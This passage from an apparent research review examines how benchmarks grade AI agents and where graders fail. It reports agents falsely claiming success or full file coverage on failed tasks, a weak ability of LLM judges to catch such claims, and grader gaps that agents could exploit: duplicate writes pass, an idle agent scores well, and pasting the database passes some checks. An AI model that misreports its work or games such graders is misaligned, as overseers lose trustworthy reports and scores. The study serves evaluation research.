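To look for errors in the other direction, a mechanical engineer judged 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. He is a co-author but wrote neither the specifications nor the grader. His verdicts matched the grader's on 82.7% of the parts, and Cohen's kappa was 0.64, below the team's target of 0.8.

Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned one L-shaped bracket, specified as having a 60 × 40 mm base and a wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands on the base and 48 mm deep if the wall is attached to the outside of the base. The grader required 40 mm, while the engineer required 48 mm. Excluding the bracket, kappa was 0.87.

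The bracket accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three conditions, and the engineer passed nine of those 13. Without the bracket, the rate is 11.1% in single attempts and 1.4% under the claim rule. The rule still helps, but the headline figure of 14.1% probably includes several agents whose only mistake was to read an ambiguous sentence differently from the people who wrote the grader.

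The width of the tolerance bands matters much less. Halving every band changed no verdict, and quadrupling every band turned only seven of the 22 silent failures in single attempts into passes. The other 15 were gross errors, such as a missing recess or holes on the wrong circle.

A machine shop would catch many of these errors when it inspected the first part against a drawing. But some firms send the CAD model straight to the machine and use it as the specification, so an inspector who compares the part with that model will find that they match. We can't tell from 13 common shapes how often such parts would reach a real workshop, especially since two of the shapes produced 19 of the 31 silent failures.

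### Network records: correcting an error everywhere it appears

The record of a network experiment, unlike a single part such as a flange, is a set of files that have to agree with one another: typically configurations, logs, a report, and a list of claims with the evidence for each. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Detect and Repair Artifact Drift in Network Experiments?*, built 52 such records from the public materials of four networking projects and planted inconsistencies in them. The agent has to find the inconsistencies, correct them in every affected file, leave sound claims unchanged, and cite evidence that exists. It also has to label claims as observed, supported or unsupported.

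A repair can look finished and still be wrong. In one record, an experiment on the software switch Open vSwitch installs several forwarding rules and later removes some of them. The agent kept both steps in the record but left in a claim that the removed rules were still in place at the end. In another, the evidence covers only how individual filters treat some test traffic, but the report claims that the network blocks that traffic end to end. The agent changed this to say that the network does not block it, which the evidence does not support either.

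An output passes only if it identifies every planted violation, completes every repair, preserves every protected claim, leaves no other breach of the contract, and contains all the required files in a form that a program can read and trace to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model, settings and agent software five times on each record, and 65.3% of the 5,980 outputs passed. The agents did best on errors visible in a single place, with pass rates of 98.9% for agents running in OpenAI's Codex, 93.8% in Cursor and 60.8% in OpenCode.

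These figures don't allow a fair comparison of the three programs, because the programs ran different sets of models. OpenCode's set included small models such as Qwen3 8B, which passed 1.2% of its runs across all the records. GPT-5.4 passed 71.2% of its runs in Codex and 72.7% in Cursor.

In the hardest group of tasks, the agent has to infer a connection that no file states. The results there were much worse, even though most of the labels were right:

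| Software | Labels correct | Violations found | Repairs completed | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 96.2% | 51.1% | 59.6% | 26.3% |
| Cursor | 93.4% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 28.4% |
| OpenCode | 60.2% | 33.9% | 35.0% | 17.0% |

### Why partial success produces few passes

Suppose a task has ten conditions and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. On average it meets nine of the ten. Its chance of meeting all ten is

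$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

All-or-nothing scoring requires a run to meet every condition, just as pass^k requires every one of k runs to succeed. An agent that meets nearly all the conditions each time can therefore fail most of its runs.

This only partly explains the network results. The Codex agents had a label accuracy of 96.2% but found only about half of the violations. Agents must find every violation to pass, so the pass rate could not have been above 51.1%. An agent can also get credit for labeling a claim as unsupported while leaving the same claim stated as fact in another file.

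Multiplying the three averages for Codex gives

$$0.962 \times 0.511 \times 0.596 \approx 0.29$$

which is close to the actual 26.3%. The same product is 31% for Cursor, where 28.4% passed. These are rough comparisons, because the averages count single obligations and a task may have several of each kind. For OpenCode the product is only 7%, well below the 17.0% that passed. Its failures were probably concentrated in the same runs. A weak model that misses the violation also tends to botch the repair and the labels, while a stronger one in the same group may get all three right.

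### What went wrong in the 2,076 failed outputs

Across all levels of difficulty, 2,076 outputs failed. Many had more than one fault, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Share of failed outputs |
|---|---|
| At least one required diagnosis or repair incomplete | 68.5% |
| Required information missing from the report | 47.9% |
| Supported content damaged or removed | 33.6% |
| Invalid structured output | 22.6% |
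| Required file missing | 7.1% |
| Planted unsupported conclusion still present | 3.9% |

At least 70% of the failed outputs contained all the required files with valid structure, so a check that the files exist and open would have accepted them. Checking for the planted conclusion would not have helped much either, because it remained in only 3.9%. Zhang and colleagues did not record whether the agents claimed to be finished, so their figures do not give a rate of false success.

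The table also gives a rough idea of how much the stricter conditions lowered the pass rate. In 31.5% of the failures, or about 650 outputs, every diagnosis and repair was complete, but the output failed for another reason, such as missing information or a damaged claim. If all of these had passed, the overall pass rate would have been 76% instead of 65.3%. Some deserved to fail, though, because deleting a true statement about which connection an experiment tested is a loss to later readers of the record.

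Some of the verdicts may also be wrong. Two tasks received no pass in 115 attempts each. Under Anthropic's guide, such tasks would count as probably broken, and Zhang and colleagues list an independent review of their answer keys as future work. Results also varied between runs. In 27.7% of agent-task pairings, the five outputs included both passes and failures. Cursor's weakest agent, GPT-5.4 nano, passed 59.6% of tasks on the first attempt but 45.4% over all five, so a single round of tests would have overstated its performance.

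### When a missing field outweighs the work

A format rule can reject an output regardless of the quality of its content. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build agents for business tasks and then tested those agents on new data. One task calls for an agent that reads a document, lists its policy violations, and returns a true-or-false field named "compliant". Claude Sonnet 4.6 built an agent that returned the policy it had applied, the violations and a summary, but not that field. The same error occurred on all 50 documents in each of three trials.

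A person could often infer the missing answer from the list of violations, but a program that sorts documents by that field could not. Srivastava and colleagues do not establish whether the listed violations were correct, so some or all of the 150 rejected outputs may have been useless anyway. They identify a plausible source of such errors in their harness, where one agent plans the work and a second writes the code from the first one's instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact field names get lost between the two agents.

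One such mistake can reduce the benchmark's main score to zero. A model builds each agent three times, and the score for each test case is based on the lowest result among the three builds. An unusable build scores zero on every case, so if two builds score 90% and the third is unusable, the main score is zero even though the average is 60%. This scoring may suit a customer who commissions one agent and puts it to work without checking it, but a developer can't tell from the zero that adding a single missing field might raise the score to 90%.

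Format gates can reject few runs over format alone. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also had coding agents build and extend other agents. In the tasks that start from an empty workspace, a run scores zero if the delivered agent doesn't launch, exceeds its time limit or produces no readable output. These gates rejected 157 of 270 recorded runs. Of those, 139 had ended with an error and 15 had run out of time, so at most three failed for something as minor as format.

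The gates also missed a silent failure. One agent extended OpenWiki, a tool that documents software. Its version passed every gate even though four of the five required kinds of output were empty in every test. It also reported that its run was complete. Only the later scoring, which was based on content, could penalize the failure.

### All-or-nothing scoring or partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring is right for a flange. If the bolts don't fit, the buyer can't use it, even if the diameter, thickness and bore are correct. The same is often true of a record that someone else will rely on. A reader who sees a score of 90% doesn't know which tenth is wrong, and finding out may take as long as checking the whole record.

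Partial credit suits work that someone can finish with little effort. A programmer may need only a minute to add a missing field, and a translated document without its index is still a translation. Partial scores also help developers see where agents fail. In the network results, they show that the Codex agents' main weakness on the hardest tasks was finding the violations, which a pass rate of 26.3% does not reveal.

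All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If each check independently has a 1% chance of rejecting correct work, about 10% of correct runs fail with ten checks and about 26% fail with 30. Real mistakes are usually less evenly spread. In the bracket's case, one disputed dimension was enough to fail the part, while partial credit would have deducted a fraction of a point.

Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches. A run that passes the gates earns points for each part of the task, but serious faults cap the total score. A translated scientific paper can score at most 75 out of 100 if the required side-by-side viewer and the file linking the two texts are missing, 45 if the translation reverses the meaning of something important, and 35 if at least a quarter of the text is missing or untranslated. The caps are in a sensible order, though their exact values are a matter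 of judgment. A language model has to decide whether a reversal is important.

A harness could catch some format errors before scoring. The CAD harness rejects a claim until the agent has seen its measurements. Similarly, a harness could reject a file that lacks a required field, tell the agent which field is missing, and let it try again. This would reveal nothing about the right answer, unless the benchmark is also meant to test whether the agent reads instructions carefully.

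Another weakness of partial credit is that the score depends on how the designer divides the task into checks. The flange with its holes on the wrong circle passes five of the six rows in the table above, so it scores 83%. If the designer replaces the pitch-circle row with a separate check for each hole, the same flange passes five of 11 checks and scores 45%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it gets zero in both cases.

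## τ²-bench and AppWorld: agents that report success on failed tasks

The CAD study counted false completion claims on 13 simple shapes. Advani looked for such claims in thousands of runs on two larger benchmarks, τ²-bench and AppWorld, and tested whether software can detect them from the record of a run alone.

### How Advani labeled the runs

The τ²-bench data consist of 9,876 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, by eight models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and phrases that signal failure, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. Advani counted the 616 runs with only completion phrases as false successes, the 753 with only failure phrases as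 honest failures, and the 361 with both or neither as ambiguous.

A person classified 200 of the failed runs before seeing Advani's labels, and the two sets of labels matched for 91.5% of the runs (Cohen's kappa 0.86). The sample contained no ambiguous runs, so this check covered only the easier cases.

The labels also depend on τ²-bench's grading. If the grader wrongly fails a run in which the agent did the job and said so, the run counts as a false success. A run also counts as a false success if the agent refunds the wrong amount and then truthfully reports that refund.

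AppWorld's labels come from comparing the agent's status field with the unit test results, so they don't depend on wording. Advani used published runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all current in 2024. Two of the four agent designs in these runs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the result. Advani excluded them and kept the two that sometimes reported failure.

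### How common false success was

| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two designs | 3,510 | 1,879 with a status | 75.8% | 41% |

The 616 false successes are 35.6% of the failed runs in τ²-bench but about 6% of all runs. A company would experience a rate closer to the second figure, since it can't tell in advance which runs will fail.

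Advani's 75.8% for AppWorld excludes 1,042 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. If all of these failed, false successes were only 49% of all failures, close to the airline and retail rates. The agents in AppWorld also failed far more often. Of the 2,014 runs in which they wrote "success", 1,425 (71%) had failed. Current models would probably do much better than that generation of agents.

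The rate also varied by model. In τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed tasks and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to conclude that the action must have worked, instead of looking up whether it had.

### Why telecom had so few

Barres and colleagues gave the telecom customer tools, half of which only read the phone's state. The airline and retail customers have no tools. If the agent says the phone works, the telecom customer can check and reply that there is still no signal, but an airline customer can't check whether the agent issued a refund. This would fit the CAD results, where agents made fewer false claims once they had to look at the measurements first.

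Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of its kind and had just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks are also graded less strictly than airline and retail tasks, which use hand-annotated goals, so some of the false successes in those two domains may be grading errors.

The choice of phrases may also lower the telecom rate, but it can explain only part of the gap. Many of the phrases concern refunds, orders and bookings, while a telecom agent would more naturally say "your data should work now". A message with none of the phrases counts as ambiguous, and only 18% of telecom failures were ambiguous. Even if all of those were false successes, the telecom rate would be about 21%, less than half the rate in the other domains.

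A direct test would run the same repair tasks twice, once with customers who can check their phones and once with customers who can't.

### Newer models and other kinds of work

More recent studies have found false claims of success in robot control, at very different rates. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents that controlled a robot arm by writing code claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts, depending on the configuration. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code did so in 82.1% of failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims, and Claude Code 69.7%, without taking another camera image, though most could have been checked that way.

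*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks such as security audits that required them to review every file. A file counted as read if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 100 runs.

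These statements about the work are false, though the report could still be right if the skipped files contained nothing important. The skipped files often did contain something important, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

The wording of a request can also lead an agent to falsely report success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a tool call that had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing. The models still reported success in 22.8% of responses. In the three models first tested, almost all the false reports came from requests that demanded a choice between given answers or asked the model to hide the failure. With neutral requests, the rate was near zero. Requiring the models to fill in separate fields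 for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut the rate across all six to 0.8%. So an agent that can see a failure will usually report it if the request doesn't push it to do otherwise. In τ²-bench and the file reviews, the agent first had to notice that something was missing.

### Why LLM judges did badly

A company that can't compare every run with a known correct result might use an LLM judge. Advani tested five judges on about 200 τ²-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and half real successes. Advani combined each judge's verdict on whether the task was complete with its stated confidence to get a suspicion score.

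AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. Across all judges and prompts, the highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Advani argues that confident closing messages mislead the judges. Three judges rated runs with completion phrases as much more complete than runs with failure phrases, but this compares false successes with honest failures, and a judge has good reason to be surer about a run in which the agent says it failed. If the closing message were the main problem, hiding it should have helped a lot, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.57 to 0.55.

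Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this mechanism in a randomized experiment on code patches. Three judges scored the same patches with and without the agent's final message. Adding the message changed the share of bad patches they accepted by at most 1.5 percentage points. This result makes Advani's explanation less convincing, though a message may have more influence in a customer-service conversation than alongside a patch.

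The judges did poorly partly because they had the conversation and the tool results but could not query the database. However, three of them also received the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, and the best AUROC was still only 0.63. A person with that list could have compared it with the agent's tool calls one by one.

On AppWorld the best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weak evidence of whether the judges were fooled. All 200 runs in that test were failures. Half the agents had written "success" and half "fail", and the judges had to tell the two groups apart from the sequence of API calls. A perfect judge would have recognized every run as a failure and given them all the same score, which yields an AUROC of 0.5.

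Advani's judges are also old. Li gave newer judges 1,240 τ-bench conversations with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agents. The results cover all failed runs, including those where the agent admitted failure.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 79% |

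About 40% of these conversations had failed. If a company kept only the conversations Claude Opus 5.5 accepted, about 20% of those would be failures, and the company would have discarded a quarter of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol missed few failures but rejected most successes, partly because it enforced a procedural rule that the database check doesn't cover.

Judges do better when they can see the evidence. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus reached AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.93 on expert-labeled web tasks, although the failures again included obvious ones. In *RUIBench*, the agents had received evidence of their failures but had not used it. A fresh judge that saw only the last camera images the agent had received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

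In *AgentHorizon* (2026), letting the judge investigate with tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) from 68.6% to 80.9%, the best result in the study, but it did not improve every model. A program that reads the records directly is still more reliable than an LLM judge where someone can write one. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a coded check of the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while an LLM judge agreed with them on 95.

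### What simple text classifiers achieved

Advani also trained classifiers to detect false successes. For τ²-bench, the classifiers count how often each word and pair of words occurs in a text, and give more weight to those found in few texts. For AppWorld, they count API calls instead. On tasks not in the training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 for τ²-bench and 0.95 for AppWorld. One prediction takes about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for an LLM judge.

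The 0.83 improves on the judges, but part of the gain may come from the labeling method. By definition, every false success contains a completion phrase and no failure phrase, while a real success has no such restriction. Advani tried to rule this out by training a classifier on the conversation without its closing message, and it still reached 0.92. In that test, however, runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

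The classifier's 0.95 on AppWorld is of little practical use. As in the judges' test, all the runs were failures, and the classifier separated those marked "success" from those marked "fail". Anyone can do that without error by reading the status field. A company needs to find the false claims among all the runs marked "success", and the AppWorld test couldn't measure that because it included no real successes.

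Advani reports that if a company has people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the τ²-bench classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The share of false successes in a sample follows from the published figures:

$$\text{share of false successes} = \frac{\text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags that are right}}{\text{share of false successes found}}$$

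The share of false successes in each sample equals the fraction of runs flagged times the fraction of flags that were right, divided by the fraction of false successes caught. For the classifier's sample, this is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge's sample, it is 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs would have found only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier's advantage on that measure stands.

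Both benchmarks are also well known and offer thousands of graded runs to learn from. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, averaged no better than 0.69. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to 0.79–0.83. To label those examples, a company must check its own records for failed runs, which is the work it hoped to avoid. The classifier can then help decide which of the remaining runs to check first.

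### Tools that return a normal reply with wrong data

An agent can accurately report what it looked up and still be wrong, because the tool itself may fail silently. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly misnamed search filters to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one such filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search with a success status code. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of the correct 4,225.

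To measure what agents do with such replies, Dip and colleagues built a catalog of 400 invented records and wrote 36 questions, such as how many tumor samples passed quality control. The catalog returns only a number, so the agent can't inspect the records. The team then planted one of six faults in the server. One drops the last search condition, another treats "and" as "or", and a third never reports more than five matches. The fault lasts for the whole run, so repeating the query gives the same wrong number. Seven open-weight models attempted each question twice under each fault.

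The models gave a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs. This rate mostly reflects the faults, since nothing in the reply was suspicious. An LLM judge had the same difficulty. The agents were wrong 71.7% of the time with its advice, and 70.8% of the time when the harness blocked every result the judge rejected.

Extra queries can expose the fault. Suppose the catalog holds 120 tumor samples, 90 of which passed quality control, and the server ignores the quality filter. A query for tumor samples that passed returns a count of 120. The harness then queries for tumor samples that did not pass, and for all tumor samples, and gets 120 both times. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they add up to 240, so at least one reply must be wrong.

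Warning the agents that a count had failed the test made surprisingly little difference, and they still gave a wrong number in 70.1% of runs. Dip and colleagues then added a short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined", and wrong answers fell to 18.2%. A prompt urging caution without the warning left 73.3% wrong, so the agents needed both the warning and permission not to give a number.

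The agents mostly stopped guessing, but they rarely found the right number. They answered "cannot be determined" or gave no count in 76.8% of the runs, and 5.0% of their answers were correct, down from 16.4% without a warning. The effect also varied by model, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%. Among OpenAI's newer models, permission reduced the wrong answers of warned agents from 11.3% to 2.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 63.2% to 45.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

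The wording of the questions may have contributed to the high rates. The agent had to return "count=" followed by a number, which left no obvious place to express doubt. Agents that fill in office forms with only a number field may behave the same way.

The most reliable remedy was to have the harness make the decision instead of the agent. The harness withheld any count that failed the test and refused answers that relied on it. With this remedy, 1.7% of answers were wrong and 95.8% were "cannot be determined". It works only for faults that keep the counts from adding up. If a server returns wrong counts that are consistent with one another, the false count passes the test.

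In this experiment, the grader had the true count from the catalog's data. A company that queries someone else's database has no true count to check against, so it would record a normal reply, a normal answer and no error.

### One assistant in daily use

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures outside a benchmark. Wu runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through chat apps. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong while every automated indicator looked normal. At the end of the study the system had 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code), and the tests kept passing through most of the incidents. A person reading the assistant's output noticed roughly 70% of the silent failures, typically because a summary looked thin or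 an expected message never came.

In one incident, a malformed character in a web text cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging mistake saved the error text in the notes that a language model used to write the day's insights. Given error codes instead of news, the model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every job in the chain finished normally, and the assistant delivered the analysis as a routine digest.

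Only four of the 22 incidents involved invented content of this kind, and one of those came from an ordinary backup script, not a model. The largest group, with eight incidents, involved setup steps nobody had carried out and diagnostic tools that were themselves blocked. One new daily job passed its tests but never ran because nobody had scheduled it. In another case, 67 of the system's own checks had been running empty code for months and reporting no problems.

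A report on a single system can show that such failures happen, trace them step by step, and prove that thousands of passing tests don't rule them out, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere. Wu selected incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the tests were bound to look bad, and the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, also classified the incidents without an outside reviewer.

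The collection also leaves out every failure that nobody had noticed by June. The failure in it that went unnoticed longest was a backup to an external drive, which kept failing for 60 days. Other failures on that computer may have gone unnoticed for longer.

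## AppWorld, WorkArena and τ-bench: what a check of the final state leaves out

A grader that compares records with the correct result can expose an agent's false claims, but only about the records it checks. Someone who asks an agent to refund one customer wants that customer to get the money and every other account to stay as it was. In program specification, a postcondition states what must become true, and a frame condition states what must stay unchanged. Frame conditions are harder to write because they cover records not mentioned in the task.

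Abrich defines the effect of a run as the records it adds, removes or updates, ignoring fields such as ID numbers and timestamps that differ harmlessly from run to run. Let $R$ be the effect the task requires and $E$ the effect of the run. For a task with only one correct outcome, the two conditions are

$$\underbrace{R \subseteq E}_{\text{postcondition}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{E \subseteq R}_{\text{frame condition}}$$

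$R$ and $E$ are multisets, so duplicates count. Suppose a task requires one payment request to Carla and the run sends two. The postcondition holds because the required request exists, but the frame condition fails because $E$ contains the request twice and $R$ contains it once.

### Editing a correct run

Abrich tested whether the graders of AppWorld and WorkArena enforce both conditions. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena sets browser tasks in ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. The method comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

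Abrich makes one change to the benchmark's reference solution. The edited version may skip or repeat the last write, enter a wrong value, or fill in a field that the task never mentioned. Abrich runs it from a clean start through the benchmark's normal actions, then uses separate queries to check the resulting records for damage before the official grader runs. A pass counts as a false pass only if those queries confirmed the damage.

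Without the independent check, the audit would have exaggerated its findings, because many repeated actions change nothing. The audit repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, and 39 passed. In 33 of those 39, AppWorld's counters recorded no additional write, and Abrich classed them as unconfirmed.

| Edit | Benchmark | Runs graded | Rejected | Harmless or unconfirmed | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
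| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Both graders enforced the postcondition, that the requested change was made, well. They rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, for example one with another amount or recipient. The nine WorkArena runs that passed with a field left out were harmless, because the form's default was already the requested value. In all 42 confirmed false passes, the run broke the frame condition, that nothing else should change.

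### Three requests required, four sent

Suppose that in AppWorld's work-dinner task, Ana, Ben and Carla each still owe $20 (the names and amounts are invented). The correct run sends each of them one Venmo payment request. The edited run repeats the last call, so Carla gets a second request for $20 and a second notification. AppWorld's counters show four new requests instead of three, which confirms the error before grading.

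AppWorld's tests check the agent's answer, which tables changed, and whether older requests are still there and unedited. The duplicate request to Carla affects none of these. The tests also compare the new requests with the expected shares by putting them in a Python dictionary with one entry per coworker. The second request to Carla overwrites the first with the same amount, so the dictionary has three correct entries. The run passes all four tests, although Carla may now pay for her dinner twice.

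The duplicate passed in all three versions of this task. It also passed in all three versions of a task that adds songs to a queue, because the tests compare sets of songs and a set holds each song only once. These six false passes come from two of the 16 templates that AppWorld uses to build the 48 tasks. The tests rejected the repeat in three other templates, including one that sends a text message and one that makes a Venmo payment. In the remaining 11, the repeat added no counted write.

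The repair added one test, called a count assertion, to each template. For the dinner, the test requires exactly one new payment request for each coworker who still owes money. For the songs, it requires the queue to grow by exactly the number requested. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends this kind of check.

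Abrich also regraded 13 runs by real agents that the original tests had passed, and the repaired tests passed them all. In one run, the agent had started playing music, which nobody had asked for. A count of songs in the queue can't detect that, so someone would have to write another test or compare the whole state of the music player.

### A warning flag that disappears

WorkArena has a more general safeguard. While the agent fills in a form, a script in the web page monitors the fields that the task does not mention and sets a flag if one of them changes. If the flag is set, the run scores zero. But the script stores the flag in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag before the grader checks it.

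Abrich scheduled 84 pairs of runs, each with a correct run and one that also filled in an extra field. In 36 pairs both runs were valid, and the grader, called once after submission, passed every run. These pairs cover 12 fields on two of the four forms. The other 48 pairs were unresolved, 27 because the hardware form assigned a new serial number that interfered with the comparison and 21 because the extra field was hidden or locked.

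BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, grades after every step. If an agent fills in a field and submits the form in one step, the grader runs only after submission, so Abrich repeated the test with a separate step for each field. When the run filled in the 12 extra fields first, the grader caught all of them. When the run filled them in last, the grader caught the four drop-down menus but missed the eight text and reference fields.

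Abrich attributes this to timing. A browser reports a change to a drop-down menu immediately, but reports a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. If the text field is the last one edited, the cursor leaves it with the click that submits the form, and the new page then clears the flag. A repaired grader that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and passed all 12 correct ones.

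An earlier version of the audit also failed silently. It counted nine runs on the hardware form as confirmed false passes, but the audit software had replaced the grader's expected serial number with another one, so the grader had compared those records with the wrong answer. No automated check detected the error. Abrich later found it by reading the code and withdrew the results.

### Why six in 48 is not an error rate

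Abrich's results don't show that AppWorld's tests accept bad work an eighth of the time, because Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' source code and aimed them at likely weaknesses. The three versions of a template also nearly always receive the same verdict, so the evidence is more fairly described as two templates in 16 than as six tasks in 48. The only unrequested change Abrich tried in AppWorld was a repeat of the last write.

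How much the gap matters depends on how often agents send the same payment request twice. Of AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those sent the same request call twice. At least six of the 29 left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, nine of them on a test that requires exactly one new request. None of these agents therefore got an undeserved pass, but the published runs do not include the two templates with the gap.

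Unrequested changes can be common in other settings. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), Qwen3-235B acted wrongly in 54 of 100 runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks, and in 35 of those 54 the only fault was extra writes. Abrich also cites a study in which Sun altered correct final records in τ²-bench, AppWorld and ToolSandbox. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes in ToolSandbox.

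An LLM judge is a poor substitute for the missing tests. Abrich notes that on AgentHorizon, the judge best at spotting side effects found them in only 24.1% of the 232 runs that had them.

The gap also matters for training, because developers use graders' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward behavior that scores well. Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the work dinner, and all three would reward the run with the duplicate as much as the correct run. Training would therefore neither teach an agent to send duplicates nor discourage it from sending them. Abrich did not train a model to test this.

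Abrich runs a company that makes tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect, and so has an interest in finding such gaps. But the code and evidence are public, and the dinner example is easy to follow from the test's logic alone.

### Full marks for doing nothing

τ-bench compares the whole database with an annotated goal, so a duplicate refund fails. Its weakness appears when the correct response is a refusal. If the task requires no change, $R$ is empty. An agent that does nothing leaves $E$ empty too, and so meets both conditions.

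This is how the agent with empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Doing nothing passes 6% of the shop tasks. For a few other tasks, the check searches the agent's reply for text from the database, so an agent can pass by pasting in the entire database. This works on 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks.

Refusals belong in a customer-service test because a company wants to know whether its agent will refuse when a customer demands a refund on a non-refundable ticket. But the final database is the same whether the agent read the rules and declined politely or never answered at all.

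Later versions of τ-bench added ways to tell the two apart. Barres and colleagues divided τ²-bench's grading into checks of the database, the facts the agent gave the customer, the actions it took, and written statements about the conversation. Each task specifies which checks count toward its score. For τ³-bench, Sierra corrected many of the older tasks and tightened their criteria.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap is still there. They tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks with runs whose correctness they knew in advance. On 23 airline tasks, an agent that does nothing still gets full marks, because the correct solution changes no record, the grader doesn't count expected tool calls, and the task requires no particular fact in the agent's messages. The written statements, which would need an LLM judge, don't count towards the score on any task.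 An idle agent would score about 46% on the 50 airline tasks, more than on the original benchmark. Some corrections to the benchmark may have changed the right answer to a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues also made near-misses from each reference solution by removing one step or slightly changing one value. On 89 tasks, the grader rejected the empty run and every near-miss. On 33 others, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught 53% of the near-misses for those 33 tasks.

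A benchmark can close the gap by requiring agents to record a refusal, as ThinkingBox does when it expects a support ticket. A simpler option is to publish the idle agent's score next to the others, since an airline score of 45% is less impressive when an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

### Corrupt success: right records, wrong conduct

Even a complete comparison of the database does not cover what the agent told the customer. Cao and colleagues counted a τ-bench run as clean only if it passed the benchmark and met six further conditions:

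- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- It stated that policy accurately.
- It did what it said it had done or would do.
- The facts it gave matched the results of its tool calls.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered every direct question.

GPT-5 judged each condition from the policy, the task's expected solution and the full conversation. The adjusted score is a product, as in an output contract:

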